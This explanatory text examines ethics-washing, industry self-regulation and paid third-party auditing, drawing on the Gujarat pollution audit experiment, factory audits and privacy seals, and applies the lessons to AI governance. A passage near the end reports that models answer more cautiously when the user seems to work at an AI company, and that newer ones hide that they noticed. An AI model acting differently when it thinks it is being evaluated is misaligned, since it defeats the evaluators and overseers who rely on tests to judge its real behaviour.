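The legal route has worked quickly, as SB 53 took effect less than two and a half years after Anthropic's first policy. But legislators mainly adopted the parts that leading developers were already carrying out, and the promise to pause, which would have burdened those developers the most, remained voluntary.

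## When does an ethics framework become ethics-washing?

A company can benefit from writing an ethics framework that binds nobody if the framework makes customers trust the company more or leads legislators to delay a law. Critics call this ethics-washing, but they use the term for several different kinds of conduct, and a framework can also fail without anyone intending to mislead.

### Where the charge came from

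*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits the term "ethics-washing" to a conference talk by Chris Marsden in May 2018. Wagner complained that companies and governments treated ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. At one panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation.

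The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 experts who wrote those guidelines. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta) reports that he and a colleague were assigned to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives, who held half the seats, pushed to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and neither appears in the final text. Metzinger (2019) reported the loss of the red lines in a presentation at the European Parliament that March.

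Metzinger used "ethics washing" to describe how companies prolong ethical debate to delay or prevent laws, and he thought politicians sometimes did the same. He still called the guidelines the best document of their kind in the world.

Later events only partly support Metzinger. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and it bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Three of the four items on his list therefore became law in some form, though the Act does not cover military uses. The guidelines did not prevent legislation, but they may have delayed it, since Klöver and Fanta report that the experts suspended their discussion of laws for several months to finish the guidelines on time.

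### Three kinds of washing

Wagner and Metzinger worried mostly about ethics replacing law, but many people use the term for misleading publicity. Hollin, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, could do any of the following:

- **Make a false claim.** Hollin advertises that it tests every release for bias, but its managers skip the tests.
- **Make a true but selective claim.** Hollin tests for bias against women and against older applicants. It publishes the good result on women and keeps quiet about the bad one on age.
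- **Regulate itself to forestall a law.** Hollin and its rivals adopt a code mainly so that legislators will leave hiring software alone. Everything they say about the code may be true, and they may even follow it.

Skipping the tests is decoupling, and it becomes a false claim only when Hollin tells outsiders that it runs them.

### Why selective claims work

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled selective environmental claims by companies. They define greenwash as publishing accurate good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad news.

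The company in the model has two activities, and each turns out well or badly. The manager only sometimes learns how an activity turned out, and can then publish the result or keep quiet, but cannot lie. The key assumption is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding a result or doesn't have one. If they knew the manager had both results, they would infer that an unpublished one was bad.

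Suppose a good result adds 12 to a company's value and a bad one adds nothing. The two are equally likely, and the manager learns each result half the time. Hollin has a good result on women and a bad one on age, and publishes only the good one. Of the companies that publish a single good result, two-thirds don't know the other result and a third are hiding a bad one. An unknown result is worth 6 on average, so outsiders value Hollin's missing result at 2/3 × 6 = 4, when they would have valued it at nothing if Hollin had published it.

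Lyon and Maxwell then add an activist who sometimes discovers the hidden failure and punishes the company for hiding it. If the activist catches one in five companies that hide a failure, the penalty must exceed 20 to outweigh the gain of 4. It must exceed 30 to end the practice altogether, because once outsiders stop suspecting companies of hiding failures, they will value a missing result at the full 6.

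Heavier penalties for greenwash can lead some companies to stop publishing results altogether. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of a good result on each activity, but has had one success and one failure. Outsiders would value it at 12 if it published both results, and at about 19 if it published nothing, because they would give it the benefit of the doubt. Once greenwash becomes too risky, the company is better off publishing nothing. Campaigns against ethics-washing could similarly reduce the total number of reports as well as the number of misleading ones. A rule requiring every company to publish the same set of results would avoid this problem.

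In the model, a good management system also makes poor performers less likely to greenwash, because outsiders won't believe that the manager didn't know about the poor performance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might have the same benefit for AI if buyers know what the holder has to monitor.

Lyon and Maxwell cite a case from the American electricity industry. Companies in a voluntary federal programme reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2003, while their emissions rose. The programme let them report successful projects without disclosing their total emissions. Electricity companies outside the programme reduced their emissions over the same period.

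### Self-regulation that keeps the law away

An industry can also head off a law by doing part of what the law would require. People have to spend time and money organising before they can win a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that voluntary restraint by the industry reduces what those people still stand to gain, until organising is no longer worthwhile.

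Suppose a law on hiring software would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign certain to win it would cost 30. The public would gain 70 by campaigning, so it campaigns. But if the industry first makes changes worth slightly more than 70, the law would add less than 30, and a campaign would no longer be worth its cost. The industry escapes the most demanding part of the law, and the public is no worse off, since it gets the 70 without campaigning. If campaigning cost 60, the industry would need to make changes worth only slightly more than 40. Self-regulation should therefore be weakest where campaigning costs most because the people harmed are scattered and hard to organise, as rejected job applicants are.

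Maxwell and his colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more when the threat was greater. A company that wants to avoid a law can therefore still do some good, so its motive alone doesn't prove that its framework is a sham.

The good outcome in the example depends on the public knowing what the industry's code is worth. If it is worth 10 but people believe it is worth 70, they don't campaign, and they end up 60 worse off than if they had. This is a serious risk with AI because buyers can't verify many of its qualities. The industry might also keep its promises only until the campaigners disband. Metzinger's complaint fits the model too, since a long debate that makes campaigning more expensive reduces how much the industry must offer to prevent a campaign.

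### The chemical industry's programme

The American chemical industry is the best-studied example of an industry accused of ethics-washing. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to join. Members assessed their own progress without outside verification.

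King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies did. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will take advantage of the programme. In plant-level data for 1988 to 2001, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Members and non-members may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure, but the data show no sign of the benefit that the programme promised.

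Industry-wide pollution was falling at the time, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A member could therefore truthfully advertise both its membership and its falling pollution, even if joining had done nothing to reduce that pollution.

The association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and was introducing outside verification, which it made compulsory from 2005. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect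 on accidents at 1,136 facilities either. One likely reason is that the auditors were certifying a management system, as they do for ISO 14001. Some other research on accidents is more favourable to the programme.

The programme's current publicity shows how hard it is for outsiders to follow an industry's record. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 45% fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. The 2025 edition instead reported a 39% fall in emissions *intensity*, which usually means emissions per unit of output. Intensity can fall while total emissions rise, so readers can't tell from the two figures whether emissions fell between the reports. But the 2024 edition also disclosed a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, which an organisation intent on greenwashing would have left out.

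King concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that programmes work when campaign groups or the threat of a law can discipline members, when somebody impartial checks compliance, and when members have a way to revise the rules.

### Does industry money make a scheme a sham?

Many people would treat industry funding as a warning sign. Van der Ven's *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance* tested this and other suspicions on 123 organisations that ran international eco-labels in 2013. It scored each organisation on 38 recommended practices, such as consulting the people affected, publishing standards and punishing violations, with a score of 1 for following all of them fully. The average score was 0.54. The lowest was 0.12, and the highest was 0.97, for the forest certifier FSC.

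Labels founded or funded by an environmental group scored higher, as did non-profit labels and those sold in many countries. Private labels scored lower than government ones. Labels that began with industry money did not score significantly lower overall, but they did worse on hiring competent auditors and checking companies thoroughly. Competition between labels made no clear difference.

Van der Ven argues that following good practice is expensive and exposes a label to scrutiny, so a scheme that exists only for show is unlikely to follow it. He accepts that his index measures procedures and shows little about how strict the standards are. It shows even less about results. The coffee scheme UTZ scored 0.89 on his index, which put it in his top five, yet the survey of Latin American coffee farmers found that it mostly made no measurable difference.

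*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is much more pessimistic. MSI Integrity, the non-profit that published it, grew out of a Harvard law clinic and spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and campaign groups jointly set and monitor standards. It concluded that these initiatives had failed to protect human rights. The people whose rights were at stake, such as farm workers, rarely had a role in running them. Companies kept control of the most important functions, such as detecting abuses and compensating victims. An initiative could also draw attention away from a problem by giving the impression that somebody was dealing with it.

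MSI Integrity still considers these initiatives good places for companies and their critics to learn and build trust, but says that governments should treat the existence of one as evidence that a law is missing. This reverses the pre-emption argument by making an initiative a reason to legislate. The verdict of failure goes somewhat further than the evidence, however, because the report also finds that little is known about what the initiatives achieve. MSI Integrity had also decided by then to campaign for changes in how companies are owned and governed.

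### Did AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangerous uses, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how many of the companies had published evidence of keeping their commitments.

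They broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple, which had the least time, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At least ten of the 16 scored zero, and the average was either 17% or 23%, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting scores for Palantir is correct. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with 92%, but half made no audio or image models and got those points automatically.

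A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Lyon and Maxwell's problem arises here too, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has failed to keep a commitment or has kept it without saying so. Silence is harder to excuse when it comes to rewards for outsiders who report flaws, since these work only if people know about them, but eight companies scored zero there as well.

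A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would surely have done anyway to sell the models. The commitments were often worded too vaguely to tell whether a company had complied. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

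The clearest signs of ethics-washing are in the companies' own accounts of their compliance. Salesforce said it rewarded people who found flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, though it had made a separate promise to report publicly. Both claims made the companies look more compliant than the evidence showed, though neither was exactly false.

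### Google's nine-day ethics council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on difficult AI issues, such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

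People often cite Google's council as an example of ethics-washing. The better argument for this is that the council was designed only to give advice, and Google could have ignored all of it without breaking any promise. The council's collapse is poor evidence of ethics-washing because it mostly shows that Google chose the members badly.

### The case against the accusation

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies use ethics as a cover, but thinks that many critics have overreacted. These critics equate ethics with advisory boards and company principles, so they dismiss moral philosophy too. But people also use moral philosophy to argue that a company's principles are too weak, and Metzinger relied on it when he objected to the EU guidelines.

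The label "ethics-washing" can also be unfair to people inside companies. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), Taylor and Dencik interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that companies varied considerably in how they used ethics. If critics call every effort ethics-washing, a company gains nothing by making a serious one and, in Lyon and Maxwell's model, may stay silent instead.

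Another defence is that critics can use even an insincere promise against those who made it. According to King, a federal government report said his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The research was influential because the industry had promised to reduce pollution, and King and Lenox could compare that promise with the data. This defence works only for promises that outsiders can check, which excludes many AI principles.

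### What the law can do

Courts can sometimes enforce a public promise. In 2002, California's highest court allowed an activist to sue Nike over statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. But in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The court held that such a code is "inherently aspirational", so publishing one is not a promise that everyone will obey it.

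The main American law against false claims is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A selective claim can also be deceptive if it leaves out an important fact. In December 2024, the Commission accused IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, of advertising its product as free of gender and racial bias without adequate evidence. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without proper tests. Hollin would face the same risk if it advertised equal treatment of men and women while its own tests showed a gap of twelve points, though it could probably say that it was "committed to fairness" without any risk.

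California's SB 53 adds a narrower rule that prohibits frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

European consumer law also distinguishes firm promises from vague ones. Under a 2005 directive, if a company says it is bound by a code, breaking it can count as misleading consumers, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable. Both legal systems therefore give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

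The EU went further in 2024 with Directive 2024/825, which bans sustainability labels unless a public authority created them or they are based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, be open to all companies that can meet them, and be able to withdraw the label. A third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the company must monitor compliance. The rules apply from 27 September 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how authorities will enforce them.

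The directive does not mention AI, but it may cover some AI labels. It defines a sustainability label as one that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics, and its preamble includes equal treatment and gender equality among the social ones. A "fair AI" badge that a company awarded to its own careers app would probably be illegal, though a badge for accuracy or security probably would not. The directive protects only consumers, so Hollin, which sells to employers, could keep displaying a badge it designed itself.

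None of these laws stops an industry from regulating itself to avoid new legislation. If the industry's claims are true, there is no deception to punish, and the only remedy is for legislators to pass a law anyway.

### Telling washing from honest failure

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for a serious framework:

1. It involves the people affected early and regularly.
2. It provides for independent outside oversight.
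3. It makes clear how and why decisions were taken.
4. It has a stable list of values and can justify the choice.
5. It does not replace human rights.
6. It explains how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict.

These questions about design are sensible to ask of a new framework, but a company's behavior once the framework becomes inconvenient is better evidence of its intentions. A framework can be honest without having all of these features, and good design doesn't guarantee that it will achieve anything.

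| Situation | Suggests washing | Suggests honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| A test gives a bad result | The company stops publishing that measure, or changes it without explanation | It publishes the result and what it plans to do |
| The rules would delay a product | Nobody responsible for the rules can stop the release | Somebody can, and sometimes does |
| The scheme stops checking | The company keeps using the label | It withdraws the claim |
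| Legislators propose the same rules | The company cites its framework as a reason not to pass them | It accepts them |

By these signs, the Marine Aquarium Council was mostly an honest failure, because it really tried to reform a difficult trade. The electricity companies that reported only their successful projects look much more like examples of ethics-washing.

No single sign is enough to show whether a framework is ethics-washing. For example, a company may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, and that objection deserves consideration. But that objection is much less convincing when the bill would require only what the company says it already does.

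## Can an auditor paid by the audited company be trusted?

Independent oversight is one of the usual tests of a serious framework, but the audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor. The best experiment on this arrangement studied auditors of polluting factories in India, who often reported false readings. They mostly stopped when someone other than the factory assigned them, paid them and rechecked their work. It is less clear which of those changes made the difference, or how well they would work for AI.

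### The conflict of interest

Suppose an auditor charges Hollin, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, $40,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for five years. If it fails Hollin and Hollin moves to a more lenient competitor, the auditor loses $200,000. Passing Hollin despite a serious fault loses it nothing unless somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 2%, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $10 million for honesty to be more profitable.

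The usual defence of letting companies pay their auditors is that a large firm with hundreds of clients may have enough to lose from a lenient audit to stay honest. Many auditors are also honest even when it costs them money. But a reputation for leniency can attract clients too. Factory auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or in separate emails to keep them out of the report.

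The audited company usually pays for the audit because it gains directly from the certificate. Buyers could pay instead, but one certificate serves many buyers, and each would prefer that another paid.

### The experiment in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report.

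The system already had many of the safeguards that people propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their licence every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence.

Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

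The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
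3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of those plants, without warning their auditors that this might happen.

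Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The rechecks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors joining the system does not fully explain the drop, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more breaches at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them.

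The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the average effect was due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to about 0.11.

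The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. That makes sense, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest reports changed plants' conduct where the regulator was likely to act on them. A private scheme would need buyers or insurers to act on its reports instead.

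The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody rechecked them, and rechecks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. This reasoning is plausible, but they did not test it. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. That is some separate evidence for paying by accuracy, though something else could have changed at the same time.

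By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The researchers warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### What makes a factory auditor report more?

Gujarat's auditors were cheap local firms, but Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied one of the world's largest auditing companies, which checks whether factories follow the codes of conduct that international brands impose. They used records of nearly 17,000 audits in 66 countries to compare each factory with itself over time. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

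| Feature of the audit | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | −8% |
| The team included somebody from the previous audit | −4% |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | about +6% |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | +7% |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more courses | about one more violation |
| A member had a graduate degree | No significant effect |
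| The visit was unannounced | No significant effect |

Who paid the auditor had a real but modest effect, which suggests that a big firm with a reputation to protect may be swayed less by payment than the auditors in Gujarat were. However, the two studies measured different things. Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, and nobody checked how many the auditors had missed. If every team overlooked the same problems, the comparison would not reveal it.

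The study was also observational. Brands nearly always decided who would pay for the audit, and they may have treated some suppliers differently from others. The researchers' interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence this decision, which makes the 8% figure more credible.

### The privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

A lax auditor can also change which companies apply for certification. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a certifier that charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

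Among sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. TRUSTe's members tended to run more complex sites, which could fail in more ways, but the difference persisted when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. In the signalling model, careless firms will buy a certificate when it is cheap. Here, careless firms seem to have wanted the seal more than careful ones did, perhaps because well-known shops needed it less.

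TRUSTe rarely punished its members. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all those that earned it had to make changes first. It also had grounds to object to the study's standard for judging sites, because TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned whether sites disclosed how they used personal data. A site could disclose this and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and he is probably right. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

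BBBOnLine, a rival seal in the same study, also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year, but it examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites, about 1%, failed SiteAdvisor's tests. With so few sites, this could be chance, but there was no sign that the seal attracted bad ones. Payment by the audited company therefore does not always ruin a scheme. But BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and issued only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new ones, while the laxer seal kept going. Strict coffee labels had similar difficulty growing.

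### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the factory had received a certificate for SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. The certifier was RINA, an Italian company. OECD Watch reports that Social Accountability Accreditation Services had accredited RINA for this work.

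How the fire started is still in dispute. A Karachi court ruled in 2020 that two men had set it because the owners had not paid extortion money, as DW reported. Dawn's *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case* (2026) reports that Pakistan's Supreme Court overturned both convictions in June 2026. According to Abbasi's *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death*, the court held that prosecutors had not proved their case beyond reasonable doubt. Arson would not excuse a bad audit, because many of the workers died behind locked doors.

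Campaigners and RINA disagree about what the auditors could have seen. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says the auditors overlooked that the factory lacked a working fire alarm and enough emergency exits. RINA (2018) replied that the factory complied with the standard when its auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed substantially in between.

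RINA's defence is believable for the locked doors, because managers can lock a door in a moment. It is harder to believe for the shortage of exits, because such a shortage does not usually develop in two months. The audit report might settle the matter, but RINA said it could not release the report for legal reasons.

In 2018, survivors and labour groups complained to the Italian National Contact Point, the government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation produced a settlement under which, according to the campaigners, RINA would have paid $400,000 to those affected. The complainants signed it, but RINA refused. The office could only make recommendations. In its final statement, *Italy* (2020), it asked RINA for a "humanitarian gesture" that would imply no liability.

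One disaster cannot show how often such audits fail, and nothing in the public record proves that RINA's fee influenced its judgement. The case does show that accreditation doesn't guarantee a reliable audit, and that a certifier may have to pay little after a catastrophe, at least through this kind of complaint. The accreditation body tightened the standard after the fire, especially on fire safety.

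### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City law has barred employers in the city from using AI software to screen applicants unless the software has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the software's seller, but either of them can pay the auditor's fee.

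In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. The law also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that uses Hollin's software could publish nothing on the grounds that its managers make the real decisions, and outsiders could not easily check that claim.

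In December 2025, the state's comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches.

The conflict of interest in New York begins before a company hires an auditor, because the company can decide that it doesn't need one. The law also doesn't forbid an employer from using software that does badly in its audit, so even a scrupulous auditor can only inform the public.

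### Auditors who need the company's permission

An evaluator of an advanced AI model often needs the developer to provide special access to the model, internal test results and staff, whereas a factory auditor can at least look around the building. A developer that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less access next time, even if it has never paid the evaluator.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. The reactions Krywko collected in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were wary. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators who share an office and go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The factory audits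 give this worry some support, though teams with a returning member reported only 4% fewer violations. Evaluators who work in the same building every day might become much closer to the staff than returning factory auditors do.

Anthropic would also keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Amodei said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects commercial and political motives to influence redactions anyway. Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. A second reader with no stake in the company could check whether each cut was justified.

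Evaluators also depend on the company's employees. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, but one of them reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. The three dispute the company's account, and OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

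An AI model may behave differently when it is being examined, a difficulty with no close equivalent in a factory audit. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not, so evaluators have more trouble noticing the change.

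Unannounced rechecks dealt with a similar problem in Gujarat, where plants knew when auditors would visit and could have run their filters just for those visits. Krywko reports that Chiodo wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour in conditions it would not identify as a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both samples of ordinary use and deliberate tests, and both require the developer's co-operation.

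### Comparing the remedies

Proposed remedies for AI audits change different parts of the arrangement. The table includes rechecks, which get less attention than the other remedies but were an important part of the Gujarat package.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of audit firms | Who may audit | Did not prevent the failures in Gujarat or Karachi |
| Certified professionals | Auditors' skill | Trained teams found more violations, but Gujarat's qualified teams still filed false reports |
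| Pooled funding | Who pays | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Random assignment | Who chooses the auditor | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Rechecks | The chance of catching a bad audit | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Liability | The cost of being caught | Little direct evidence |

Accreditation and professional certificates mostly address incompetence, which is a real problem in AI because there is no settled method for a rigorous audit and few people have the skills. Britain plans to begin with individual auditors, by preparing for a professional certificate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that over 524 companies make up the British market for AI assurance, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but that third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. The department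 also hopes the market will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Clients do not always prefer strict auditors, so a government that wants auditors to be strict and their industry to grow may have to choose between the two.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is closer to the Gujarat model. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, under direct government oversight, that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to companies. Companies would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly.

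Because the fees would be opt-in, a developer could leave the scheme after a harsh report, so it would still have some power over the auditors who depend on its money. Gujarat's plants could not opt out of their assigned auditor. A law or a large customer could remove the developer's power by accepting only audits from the clearinghouse. The proposal also calls for neutral assignment, which need not be random. An official who matches auditors to companies by hand can consider expertise, but the companies could lobby that official.

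Pure random assignment would be awkward for advanced AI because few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to put a lot of work into understanding a client. A clearinghouse could draw at random from a shortlist of qualified evaluators and keep each one in place for a few years. The drawback is that evaluators would grow more familiar with the developer's staff.

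Rechecks may be easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because a second team can run the same tests on a stored copy of the same model, whereas river pollution changes from day to day. The developer would have to keep the copy and let the second team use it.

Holding auditors liable makes bad audits more expensive for them, while the audited company still chooses its auditor. Edelman suggests that a certifier should be liable for negligence when it falls short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe's terms, by contrast, prohibited users from relying on its seal. Heavier liability would raise the price of audits, and cautious auditors might refuse the riskiest clients or limit themselves to narrow checks they could defend in court.

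Liability also works only when somebody discovers the failure and can trace it to the audit. If the auditor in the first example has a 2% chance of exposure, a court would need to impose an enormous penalty to change the auditor's behaviour. A factory fire is obvious, but a rejected applicant may never learn that Hollin's software was biased, let alone that an auditor had approved it.

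## How far do lessons from timber, coffee and factories apply to AI?

Most of the evidence on private rules comes from industries that sell physical goods. But the technical standards behind Wi-Fi and the internet are private rules too, and companies worldwide follow them with hardly any audits or campaigns. The troubles of forest certification and fair trade would be a poor guide to the future of AI ethics standards if those standards could spread the same way.

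### Why networking standards need no enforcement

A laptop with an incompatible wireless system would be almost impossible to sell, because it could not connect to anyone's router. Suppose adapting a product to a networking standard costs its maker 10, and each other company that uses the standard adds 1 to the product's value. The maker gains from adopting the standard once more than ten others have, and each company that adopts it makes it more attractive to the next.

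Suppose a fairness test also costs Hollin, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, 10. Its software works equally well whether or not its rivals run the test, so Hollin gains nothing when they do. It needs some other reason to run the test, such as a customer who requires it.

Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, base their argument on a difference between networking and machine learning. Companies adopt networking standards because they have to conform in order to join a network, but they have no such reason to adopt standards for machine learning, even though it is also digital. Prominent efforts to govern machine learning had centred on bodies that write networking standards, such as IEEE. In the preprint, Matus and Veale (2021) predict that this approach is "likely to fail" for qualities that buyers cannot observe.

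They think certification for sustainability, especially of commodities, is a better model because the two fields have similar problems:

- **Credence qualities.** In AI, these include how a developer collected its data and how much carbon it emitted in training a model.
- **Unequal supply chains.** Wealth and control tend to collect at the centre of an industry, while places at the edge have less of both.
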